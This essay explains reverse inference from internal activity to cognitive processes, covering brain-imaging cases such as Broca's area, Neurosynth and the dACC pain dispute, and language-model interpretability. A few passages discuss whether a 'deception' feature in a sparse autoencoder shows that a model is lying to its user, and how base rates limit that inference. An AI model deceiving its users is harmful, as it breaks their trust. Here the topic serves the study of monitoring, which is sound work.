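# Reverse inference from internal activity to cognitive processes in brains and language models

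## What reverse inference is and what gets recorded

Reverse inference means inferring from activity inside a system that the system is carrying out a particular cognitive process, such as retrieving a memory or anticipating a reward. Neuroscientists do this when they see a brain region become active in a scan and conclude that the person was afraid or was doing arithmetic. Most experiments work in the opposite direction, with the experimenter having people do something and looking for the regions that respond. Researchers who study large language models, the networks behind chatbots, now also use reverse inference when they conclude from an active component inside a model that the model is recalling a fact or deceiving its user.

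One much-discussed example is a 2004 study of revenge, *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*. De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues asked why people pay to punish cheats when they gain nothing from it, and suspected that punishing feels good. In their game, two anonymous players start with 10 money units each. Player A can send his 10 to player B. The experimenter quadruples the gift, so B holds 50. B then returns half or keeps everything. If B keeps everything, A has one minute to decide how many punishment points to assign him, up to 20. Fifteen men played A. The team analysed the 14 who trusted B with their money, and scanned their brains during that minute with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer.

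Each man faced four versions of the betrayal. In three of them, punishment was free for A and costly for B, costly for both, or symbolic, so that B lost nothing. In the fourth, a random device had made B's choice, so A had nobody to blame. The caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum deep in the brain, was more active when A wanted to punish and could do so than when he lacked the desire or the means. The team found this activation in all five comparisons where they had predicted it. Earlier recordings from monkeys and scans of people playing for money had linked the striatum to reward, so de Quervain and colleagues concluded that the caudate's activity reflected the satisfaction A expected from punishing.

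### The argument and its flaw

In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, cited this study as one where reverse inference is central to the conclusion. He set out the general form of the argument in three steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task comparison A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were supposedly engaged in cognitive process X.
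3. So the activity of Z in this study shows that task comparison A engaged X.

Here Z is the striatum, X is reward, and A is (for instance) effective punishment compared with symbolic punishment.

The conclusion does not follow. Logicians call this affirming the consequent: if X then Z; Z; therefore X. Rain always comes with clouds, but plenty of cloudy days are dry. The argument would be valid if the second step were that Z is active if and only if X is engaged, but few brain regions are close to that exclusive. The anterior cingulate cortex is a standard example. Many papers took its activity as a sign of cognitive conflict, the clash between competing responses, because early experiments had found that it responds to conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development* recounts later findings that physical or mental effort activates the same region even without conflict.

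Reverse inference depends on selectivity, which is how much more likely the activity is when the process is engaged than when it is not. Bayes' theorem combines selectivity with prior belief to give a degree of confidence that the process is engaged. Activity in a region that responds to almost everything is therefore almost no evidence for the process of interest, however reliably the region responds to it.

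The punishment study had more evidence than the bare schema requires. The team named the region in advance, so the prediction could have failed, and questionnaires confirmed that the men wanted to punish B in exactly the conditions where B had cheated deliberately. The team also compared the 11 men who imposed the maximum penalty when punishment was free. Their penalties were identical, so differences in penalty could not explain differences in their caudate activity, and those with higher activity later spent more of their own money on punishing when it was costly. This is decent support for a link with motivation. It is less clear that the evidence singles out satisfaction, because de Quervain and colleagues themselves describe the dorsal striatum as a place where reward information meets the planning of goal-directed action, and a man intent on revenge is planning such an action whether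 or not he expects to enjoy it. In the other case that Poldrack discusses, the inference rests almost entirely on which region was active. Researchers scanned mother rats, saw more striatal activity during suckling than after cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

Poldrack did not want to ban reverse inference. He wrote that nearly every imaging paper uses it somewhere, including his own, usually to explain unexpected activity in a region. Neuroscientists mostly look for mechanisms rather than deductive laws, and a deductively invalid argument can still be useful for that purpose. The philosopher Charles Peirce used the term abduction for this kind of reasoning, in which someone proposes an explanation because it would account for an observation, and then tests it. If the striatum is unexpectedly active, the idea that the task might be rewarding is a good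 reason to run another experiment. Poldrack also pointed out that inferring a mental process from slow response times has the same weakness.

### What a brain scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), one of the most widely used tools in this research, detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons in part of the brain become more active, the local blood supply increases by more than they need, so the blood there becomes richer in oxygen. The scanner can detect this change because oxygenated and deoxygenated blood differ magnetically. The signal is slow and coarse. According to the review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, it peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, and researchers usually measure it in blocks of tissue several millimetres wide, called voxels. Each voxel contains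 a great many neurons.

To decide which voxels are "active", analysts first predict the signal over time in a voxel that responds perfectly to the task, given when the stimuli began and how slowly blood responds. They then count a voxel as activated if a statistical test shows that its recorded signal matches this prediction closely enough, as *Functional MRI in the Investigation of Blast-Related Traumatic Brain Injury* describes.

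The signal also shows changes rather than absolute levels, so "active" always means more active than during something else. Researchers therefore use a contrast, which compares a target condition that includes the process of interest with a control condition that, ideally, matches it in every other respect. The PET study did this too. Subtracting activity during symbolic punishment from activity during free punishment removes whatever the two conditions share, such as the anger and the choice of a number of points. The remaining difference reflects the power to reduce B's earnings and anything that comes with that power.

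The result of a contrast depends on the control condition. When de Quervain and colleagues compared costly punishment with symbolic punishment, they found activation in the caudate. When they compared the same costly punishment with free punishment, they instead reported two areas at the front of the brain, which they took to be weighing satisfaction against cost. Even a well-controlled contrast supports only the ordinary inference from task to brain. As *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* points out, it gives no evidence that the region is specific to the process.

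In October 2011 *The New York Times* ran an opinion piece that neglected this point, written by the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom under the headline "You Love Your iPhone. Literally." Lindstrom and a neuromarketing firm had scanned eight men and eight women, aged 18 to 25, while they heard or watched an iPhone ringing. He reported a flurry of activity in the insular cortex, which he described as the seat of feelings of love and compassion, and concluded that the subjects loved their phones. *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, a set of lecture slides by Poldrack, reproduces the key passage.

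Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter, which the newspaper shortened for print. *NYT Letter to the Editor* (Poldrack, 2011) gives the full text, which argues that the insula is not selective because it is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. The letter also says that in studies of decision making, insula activity is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones. Even the second step of the schema was doubtful here, because the best-known imaging studies of love had found activity in reward areas and none in the insula, according to a remark by Poldrack quoted in Tal Yarkoni's blog post *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*. Four years earlier, the same newspaper had printed a piece on voters' brains that interpreted insula activity at the sight of the politician John Edwards as disgust, whereas the later piece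 interpreted insula activity as love for a phone. Neither piece rested on peer-reviewed results.

### What researchers record in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer until it can predict the next token. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is one number.

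Early researchers interpreting networks looked for neurons that matched a recognisable concept, and found some. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, a survey of the field's reasoning, that what a network represents often doesn't line up with individual neurons. Many researchers therefore study features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that someone has interpreted, and each direction is a particular weighted mix of many neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network could in principle represent many more concepts than it has neurons, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than there are neurons.

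The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller kind of network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the list of activations at one token. The autoencoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each of its $F$ features, and then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from them:

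$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The dot product measures how well $\mathbf{x}$ matches the pattern $\mathbf{w}_i$, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, and $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

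$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes total feature activity, weighted by $\lambda$, and drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. A feature "fired" on a token if its $f_i$ was above zero.

The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features. In each of the three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. To interpret one of the others, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. One feature's top passages all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so researchers named it after the bridge. The name is an interpretation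 based on the strongest activations, and it may not describe what the feature does when it activates more weakly.

A circuit is a set of parts, such as features or neurons, that work together to carry out a computation. Hu and colleagues give the example of a circuit for finding the indirect object of a clause. In "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a coat to", the next word should be "Anna". Earlier researchers had traced how a group of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, interact to produce that word.

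### From a feature to a process

Templeton and colleagues found some features related to lying and deception. Suppose one of these fires while the model is answering a question. Concluding that the model is deceiving the person who asked would be a reverse inference of the form Poldrack described: the feature fired in other cases when deception was present, and it fired here, so deception is going on now. As with brain regions, the strength of this inference depends on how selectively the feature fires when deception is present.

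Another gap is that volunteers in the earlier reward studies actually received rewards, whereas a deception feature gets its name from passages of text that usually only describe deception. Templeton and colleagues report that their features respond both to concrete instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it. A model that summarises *Othello* honestly still needs to represent deceit.

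Researchers studying a model can read all of its activations and run any input through it again, which gives them two large advantages over neuroscientists. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, describes recording every neuron in a network for millions of inputs, with no recording noise, and returning later to the same, unchanged neurons. By contrast, the punishment team scanned only the four rounds in which B kept the money, partly to limit the men's exposure to radioactivity. A neuroscientist who wonders what else activates the insula has to search other people's publications, whereas someone studying a model can run more text through it and look, if they have access to its internals. Companies often keep those private.

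Researchers can read every number in the model and still not know what it is doing. The autoencoder leaves part of the activity unexplained, and Hu and colleagues stress that its features are not the only way to divide up the rest. They also distinguish information that is present in the activations from information that the model uses. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from activations, can succeed even if the model doesn't use that property to produce its answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene by removing activity (ablation) or adding it (steering).

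A cognitive process also differs from a capability. A process is something a system carries out on a particular occasion, while a capability is what it can do across a range of conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. Someone who speaks Portuguese keeps the capability while asleep. Templeton and colleagues rely on a similar distinction when they warn against reading too much into their deception features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are three different things. An activation is a record of one occasion, so it bears most directly on the process. If a deception feature stays inactive through a thousand ordinary questions, that is weak evidence that the model could not deceive anyone, since those questions may not have prompted it to. If the feature activates during a real lie, that does not show that the model can lie reliably or about other things.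 Finding such a feature among 34 million is also compatible with the model recognising lies in novels but never lying itself.

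## Calculating what an activation tells you

Bayes' theorem turns the selectivity of a brain region, or of a feature in a language model, into a number. Write $C$ for "the process is engaged", $A$ for "the region is active", and $P(C \mid A)$ for the probability of $C$ given $A$. The probability that both hold equals $P(C \mid A)\,P(A)$, and it also equals $P(A \mid C)\,P(C)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $P(A)$ gives the theorem:

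$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A)}$$

The same equation holds with "not $C$" (written $\neg C$) in place of $C$. Dividing one by the other removes $P(A)$ and leaves the odds form:

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\neg C \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The fraction on the far right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at the scan that the process is engaged. The likelihood ratio, in the middle, is the measure of selectivity. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, and odds of $o$ correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$. The likelihood ratio here is also the Bayes factor, the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds.

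Poldrack illustrates Bayes' theorem with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, clouds appear on 30%, and every rainy day is cloudy. Then 10% of days are cloudy but dry. That is one in eight dry days, so clouds are eight times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. The prior odds of rain are 1 to 4, and seeing clouds raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67.

### The Broca's area example

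Poldrack then worked through a real case, in which activity in Broca's area, at the left front of the brain, is taken as evidence of language use. He searched BrainMap, a database of published imaging results, for comparisons that reported activation inside a 20 mm wide cube around a point in that area. In September 2005 the database held 3,222 comparisons from 749 papers.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
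|---|---|---|
| Activated the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Did not activate it | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The cube was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 0.191, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 0.085. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is therefore about 2.3. By a convention that Poldrack attributes to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. Activity in the cube is therefore only weak evidence of language processing, even though this is one of the most famous pairings of a brain region with a mental function. Inactivity is even weaker evidence against language processing. About 81% of the language comparisons did not activate the cube, compared with 92% of the others, so an inactive cube lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

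The probability that language is involved, given the activation, depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.69. Language comparisons make up 27% of the database, and using that share as the prior gives a posterior of 0.45, which is the proportion of language comparisons among those that activated the cube (166 of 365). With a prior of 0.1, the posterior is 0.20, so it is still four times as likely that language is not involved.

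The ratio of 2.3 is uncertain. If all 3,222 comparisons were independent, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 2.7. But they come from 749 papers, an average of more than four per paper. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, object that nobody knows how many comparisons use the same or very similar tasks, and that these repeats should not count as independent evidence. Repeats make the true interval wider, and a popular task could also shift the ratio. The database codes also record the kind of task used in each comparison, which is only a stand-in for whether people were using language.

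Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other widths around the same point. The table gives his Bayes factors and the posteriors they imply (those for 20 mm come from the exact counts).

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior if prior is 0.5 | If prior is 0.27 | If prior is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
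| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

A bigger cube includes more tissue that responds to other things. Researchers often equate Broca's area with a part of the left inferior frontal gyrus whose volume, according to Poldrack, is about that of a 28 mm cube, so many everyday inferences from "Broca's area" are probably weaker than his main example. The figure of 4.5 calls for some caution, though. The smallest cube has less than 1% of the volume of the 20 mm one, so fewer reported activations fall inside it. It also closely surrounds a spot that Poldrack chose because an earlier study had found it active during language tasks.

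These ratios don't depend on why the region and the process go together. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes predictive from functional reverse inference. Predictive inference needs only a reliable sign that the process is under way. Functional inference adds that the region's function is to carry out the process. If one region performs a computation and always triggers a second region, activity in the second is just as good a sign of the computation. Doctors likewise use haemoglobin A1C as a marker of diabetes. A likelihood ratio supports predictive inference, but functional inference needs further evidence.

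### Why the prior depends on the task

The 27% share reflects what neuroscientists chose to publish on, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular person in a scanner is using language. The prior can be close to 1 if volunteers are reading sentences, but should be much lower if they are watching flashing lights. Poldrack notes that the prior is strictly $P(C \mid T)$, the probability of the process given the task $T$, and that he leaves out the $T$ only for simplicity. He chose a prior of 0.5, although he expects it to be fairly low in most real uses because people usually turn to reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process they care about.

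An experimenter can raise the prior by picking a task that probably engages the process, or by collecting behavioural evidence. Poldrack's example of behavioural evidence comes from a 2001 study of moral dilemmas by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who used brain activity to argue that emotion affects some moral judgements more than others. In "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several people, volunteers took longer to answer when they approved of the act than when they rejected it. In impersonal dilemmas the pattern reversed. Greene's team read the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If that reading is plausible, the response times raise the odds that emotion was involved before the scan is considered, by an amount that depends on their own likelihood ratio.

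### Restricting the comparison to one task

People have read Poldrack's critique as harsher than he intended. In a 2013 blog post, *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, he complained that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had begun to pervade peer reviews, and said he would never use it in one himself. More recently, the philosopher Adina Roskies considers reverse inference "overly maligned", according to UC Irvine's notice of her talk, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025).

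The post was a response to the psychologist Florian Hutzler, whose defence appeared in print as *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014). Hutzler proposed calculating the inference within a given task, and called the resulting quantity task-specific functional specificity. Del Pinal and Nathan likewise argue that confidence in a reverse inference should be judged against the relevant tasks. This changes the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. "The process is absent" covers everything else that the person might be doing, so the denominator is an average over those alternatives, $D_1, D_2$ and so on:

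$$P(A \mid \neg C, T) = \sum_i P(A \mid D_i, T)\,P(D_i \mid \neg C, T)$$

Restricting the comparison to one task can strengthen or weaken an inference, because the task makes some other explanations for the activation more likely and rules others out. Suppose a region is active on 60% of occasions when the process is engaged and, across all tasks, on 30% of occasions when it is not. The ratio is 2. If the task involves almost nothing else that activates the region, so that the 30% falls to 5%, the ratio rises to 12, which is strong evidence by Jeffreys' convention. But if the task is hard, and effort alone activates the region half the time, the ratio falls to 1.2.

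*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* recommends designing studies to reduce false alarms, in which the region activates but the process of interest is not responsible. In the invented case, a control condition that requires the same effort would help.

Poldrack accepted Hutzler's analysis but disputed how often it applies. He replied that people rarely make reverse inferences from data on very similar tasks, and almost always make them in "task domains where one doesn't know what to expect". The iPhone article is an example, since there was no collection of earlier scans of people hearing their phones ring, sorted by whether they loved their phones. The method needs such a collection because estimating both likelihoods within a task requires scans of people doing the task with the process and without it, and a way to tell those scans apart that doesn't rely on the same brain activity.

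If a task nearly always engages the process, the conclusion is secure but the scan adds very little. With a prior of 0.95, the Broca's area ratio raises the probability only to 0.98. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that neuroscientists judge reverse inferences by both the posterior and the Bayes factor without discussing how they relate, although the two can rank hypotheses differently. The posterior is the probability of the process given the activation, but only the Bayes factor measures how much the activation contributed to it.

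Hutzler's approach works best where the process varies within a familiar task and researchers already know the region well. Poldrack and Wagner had described such a case in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (2004). Processing the sounds of words and processing their meanings are associated with different patterns of activity within the prefrontal cortex, so if you know that someone is processing words, the location of the activity helps you tell which kind of processing it is. The cube from the Broca's area example would be a poor choice here, because Poldrack took its centre from a study that had found that point active for both kinds.

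### Comparing two named hypotheses

The philosopher Edouard Machery's defence, also from 2014, uses no priors. He adopts likelihoodism, the view that likelihoods alone measure how far evidence supports a hypothesis. On this view, an activation favours one process over a named rival if the activation is more probable given the first process than given the second. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, call this property diagnosticity and contrast it with selectivity, which compares a process with everything else.

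The difference matters because Poldrack's likelihood ratio depends on priors. Its denominator averages over all the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. Comparing against a single rival removes the average, but the ratio then depends heavily on which rival you choose. Calzavarini and Cevolani quote an example from Tal Yarkoni in which difficult memory tasks activate part of the prefrontal cortex 80% of the time, and so do pain and several other things. The ratio for memory against pain is therefore 1, so the activation doesn't favour memory. Against a rival that activated the region only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 8.

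Del Pinal and Nathan describe an experiment that suits this approach. People usually demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which is called the endowment effect. Owning goods may make them more attractive, or parting with them may be distressing. In 2008, Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned volunteers who were buying, selling, or choosing between money and goods such as iPods and digital cameras. They reasoned that if ownership made goods more attractive, the nucleus accumbens, a region whose activity goes with liking a product, should be more active when people looked at goods to sell than at goods to buy. If parting with goods was distressing, the insula should show that increase. The right insula was more active when people were selling, and its activity correlated with the size of the endowment effect. The accumbens showed no such increase.

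This is evidence for distress over attraction, but for a likelihoodist its strength also depends on how probable the insula activity would be if attraction were the cause. Del Pinal and Nathan concede that the attraction theory is compatible with some distress as a side effect. The insula could also be active without distress, since the letter about the iPhone article reported that it is active in as many as a third of imaging studies. If the insula would be active at about that rate under the attraction theory, its activity alone can favour distress by a factor of 3 at most, even if distress always activates it. The correlation and the inactive accumbens also support distress, as do other experiments, which found that owners don't rate their goods as more attractive than non-owners do.

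Multifunctional regions therefore remain a problem for comparative inferences, because comparing a theory with a rival helps only if the two make different predictions about the region. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of Greene's theory of moral judgement, describes a similar objection from the philosopher Colin Klein. Klein argued that if the regions Greene's team relied on are not tied to a specific emotional or cognitive function, their activation is "an extremely weak test" of the theory.

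A hypothesis that beats one rival may still be a poor explanation. Calzavarini and Cevolani connect reverse inference to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's worry that someone who picks the best available explanation may be picking the best of a bad lot. In *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on the blog Error Statistics, the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects that with enough hunting it is easy to find a hypothesis that fits the data better than the one you started with. Anyone who has seen a scan can propose a process that always activates exactly those voxels, which gives the data a probability of 1 and beats every competitor that wasn't tailored to the scan. Knutson's comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because both explanations had independent motivation and earlier studies had linked each of them to its region.

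Many critics add that likelihoods alone can't tell you what to believe. Suppose a deception feature in a language model is 50 times likelier to fire when the model is deceiving someone than when it is answering honestly, and the model deceives in one answer out of a thousand. When the feature fires, the evidence strongly favours deception, but the probability of deception is still below 5%. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, answers the most detailed version of this criticism, by Greg Gandenberger, and argues that likelihoods can guide comparative belief even when nobody has well-grounded priors. That may be enough for a psychologist choosing between two theories, but someone deciding whether to act when the feature fires also needs the prior probability of deception.

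### Using several regions at once

The philosopher Clark Glymour and the psychologist Catherine Hanson (2016), among others, propose basing the inference on networks of regions, a possibility Poldrack raised in 2006. Two regions' ratios can be multiplied if the regions respond independently of each other, both when the process is engaged and when it isn't. If each had a ratio of 2.26, like the Broca's area cube, activity in both would give a ratio of about 5.1. A prior of 0.1 would then rise to 0.36, compared with 0.20 with one region.

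However, regions in a network tend to become active together, and in the extreme case where two are always active together, observing the second adds no information. A second region helps most when the two share one function but differ in their others. If one responds to language and pain, and the other to language and music, then joint activity points to language, although the person could also be in pain while listening to music. McCaffrey and Machery think that networks may prove far more selective than single regions. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson doubts this, arguing that networks can also serve many functions. McCaffrey and Machery consider his concern speculative until there is more evidence.

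## Estimating a brain region's selectivity from databases of published studies

A brain region's selectivity is hard to measure in one laboratory because it requires scans of people doing many unrelated things, so researchers estimate it from databases of published results. Poldrack's figures for Broca's area came from BrainMap, whose contributors enter papers by hand. Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and three colleagues introduced Neurosynth in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). It collects results automatically, so it covers far more papers than BrainMap but has much less information about each.

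### How BrainMap and Neurosynth work

Both databases depend on a reporting convention. Neuroscience papers usually list the peak of each activated area as three coordinates, which give its position in millimetres from left to right, back to front and bottom to top in a standard brain. Because laboratories use the same standard brain, anyone can combine peaks from different papers.

A BrainMap contributor enters each comparison in a paper separately. The entry includes the coordinates, the volunteers, the stimuli, the instructions and the response. The contributor also chooses a type of task and a behavioural domain, such as emotion or perception, from fixed lists. Because this work is slow, Poldrack had only 749 papers to search in 2005.

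Neurosynth replaces the contributor with software, which works in five steps:

1. It finds the tables of activations in online articles and copies out the coordinates.
2. It lists the terms that occur often in each paper, in recent versions using only the abstract.
3. It links every coordinate in the paper to every one of those terms.
4. It marks each voxel within 10 mm of a coordinate as active in that study, and all others as inactive.
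5. For each term and each voxel, it counts how many studies with and without the term were active there.

An early version covered 5,809 papers from 17 journals. According to Poldrack, its software extracted coordinates with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 97% when checked against a database compiled by hand. Coordinates missed at random barely change a likelihood ratio, because they lower both frequencies by about the same proportion, but false coordinates pull the ratio towards 1. *Gene Expression Correlates of the Cortical Network Underlying Sentence Processing* reports that version 0.6 of the database contained 413,429 peaks from 11,406 studies, or about 36 per study.

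The third step loses the most information. For example, *Organization of felt and seen pain responses in anterior cingulate cortex* (Morrison and Downing, 2007) covers both feeling pain and seeing it. Its Neurosynth record lists 35 coordinates and gives "pain" a weight of 0.631, but doesn't mark which coordinates belong to felt pain. The record also links the paper to "conjunction", the name of a statistical method.

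### Two maps from the same counts

Here $A$ means that a study reported activity at a given voxel, and $T$ means that it used a given term. Neurosynth can produce two maps for each term. One contains $P(A \mid T)$, the proportion of studies using the term that reported activity at each voxel. Database users call this a forward inference map, though the psychologist Richard Henson uses "forward inference" to mean choosing between theories by comparing patterns of activity. The other, called a reverse inference map, concerns $P(T \mid A)$, the probability that a study used the term given that it reported activity at the voxel. Calculating $P(T \mid A)$ requires a prior probability for the term.

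This prior can be the term's actual frequency in the database (an empirical prior), but Neurosynth's website set it to 0.5 for every term. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is $L/(1+L)$, where $L$ is the likelihood ratio, so a displayed probability of 0.80 means that activity at that voxel is four times as likely in studies that use the term as in studies that don't. It does not mean that 80% of the studies reporting activity at that voxel used the term.

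The table gives an invented example with 10,000 studies, 560 of which were active at one voxel.

| | "Pain" | "Motor" | "Itch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies using the term | 400 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Active among these | 80 (20%) | 180 (9%) | 12 (24%) |
| Active among the others | 480 of 9,600 (5%) | 380 of 8,000 (4.8%) | 548 of 9,950 (5.5%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 3.2 to 5.0 | 1.6 to 2.2 | 2.6 to 7.2 |
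| $P(T \mid A)$, prior 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| $P(T \mid A)$, empirical prior | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| z-score | 12.8 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

The website's reverse inference map displayed the z-scores in the last row. A z-score measures how surprising the counts would be if the term and the activity were unrelated, and chance alone would produce a value above 3.1 only about once in a thousand tries. Z-scores depend on the number of studies as well as the strength of the association, so doubling every count in the table would raise each z-score by about 40% without changing the likelihood ratios. "Motor" has less than half the likelihood ratio of "itch" but a higher z-score because it is a more common word.

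### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

The best-known dispute about these quantities concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a strip of tissue on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Neuroscientists have linked it to pain, conflict between responses, executive control and salience (the detection of things that deserve attention). In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used Neurosynth, which then held 10,903 studies, to choose between these accounts.

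They started with 21 terms in four groups, one for each account. The forward map for every term showed some activity in the dACC. The reverse maps showed almost none there, except those for "pain", "painful" and "noxious". They then compared one term from each group at eight evenly spaced points along the midline of the dACC: "pain" (410 studies), "executive" (531), "conflict" (246) and "salience" (222). With a z-score threshold of 3.1, "pain" was significant at seven points, "conflict" at one, and the other two terms at none.

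Lieberman and Eisenberger compared two terms by subtracting one z-score from the other and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. The z-score for "pain" was significantly higher at all seven points. Its highest z-score in the dACC, 11.98, also exceeded the highest z-scores for "executive" (6.67), "salience" (6.09) and "conflict" (5.46) anywhere in the brain. They concluded that pain was the best general account of what the dACC does. More speculatively, they suggested that the dACC monitors goals related to survival, with pain as one instance.

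Yarkoni criticised the paper on his blog, and the two psychologists replied on Lieberman's. Yarkoni then answered their reply point by point in *Still not selective* (2015). His main statistical complaint was that a z-score does not measure selectivity. Suppose one term has a probability of 0.65 estimated from 1,000 studies and another has 0.80 from 100 studies. Testing each probability against 0.5 gives z-scores of 9.5 and 5.9. By the subtraction test, the first term is significantly stronger, but a direct test of the two proportions correctly shows that the second is higher.

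Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that they had never meant to compare the sizes of effects. They wanted to know how much evidence had accumulated for attributing dACC activity to each process, and they distrusted the probabilities for rare terms. If a coin lands heads on both of two tosses, the estimated probability of heads is 100%, but two tosses are too few to trust that estimate. Their worry about small samples is reasonable, but z-scores don't solve it, because they combine the strength of an association with the amount of data. A likelihood ratio with an interval around it shows the two separately. In the invented table, the intervals for "pain" and "itch" overlap so much that we can't tell from the data which is more selective, whereas the subtraction test would rank pain far above itch.

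They also argued that frequency couldn't explain their result, since common terms such as "motor" (1,910 studies) barely appeared in the dACC while "noxious" (85 studies) covered much of it. This rules out frequency as the whole explanation. But a real association of a given strength still gets a larger z-score when more studies use the term, so z-scores are still a poor way to compare the region's selectivity for terms that differ in frequency.

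#### Base rates and rival terms

Yarkoni's other statistical argument was about base rates. "Pain" occurs in about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth and "motor" in about 18%. Using these frequencies as priors, he found that the probability of "pain" given activity was no higher than 10% in most of the dACC. "Motor" was more probable than "pain" throughout the region, even though its z-scores were lower in most of it. He considers a prior of 0.5 obviously unrealistic, but he doesn't consider the database frequencies realistic either, because pain could be ten times as common in real brains as it is in the database.

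This argument shows that dACC activity is a poor reason to conclude that someone is in pain. It is a weaker argument against selectivity, since "motor" may rank first only because of its high base rate, as it does in the invented table.

Other terms have likelihood ratios as high as pain's, which is a more serious problem for Lieberman and Eisenberger. At one dACC point, with a prior of 0.5, Yarkoni found posterior probabilities of 86% for "experiencing", 82% for "pain" and 81% for "empathic", which correspond to likelihood ratios of 6.1, 4.6 and 4.3. At another point, "aversive" and "anxiety disorders" were both at 79% and pain was lower. He also compared pain directly with several other topics, using only studies that involved pain or the other topic but not both. The dACC was active significantly more often for pain than for emotion or touch, but not significantly more often than for salience,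 fear or autonomic control (the regulation of functions such as heart rate). These comparisons had little statistical power, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the dACC is active equally often for pain and these topics.

The same caution applies to the original paper, in which Lieberman and Eisenberger treated the absence of significant reverse-inference results for conflict, executive control and salience as evidence that dACC activity doesn't point to those processes. Yarkoni objected that a non-significant result can't establish that there is no association. At one location that Lieberman and Eisenberger discuss, the posterior probability of "conflict" given activity was 0.61 with a prior of 0.5, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. This association was not significant, but it could be real and weak.

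#### What "selective" should mean

In their reply, the two psychologists distinguished a strong sense of "selective", in which only pain activates the dACC, from a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other processes of interest do. They said they had meant the weak sense and would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated" in the title. They had left fear and autonomic control out of the main comparison because they grouped both with pain as distress-related explanations. Their supplementary maps had linked fear, distress and negative affect to smaller patches of the dACC, and reward to its front end.

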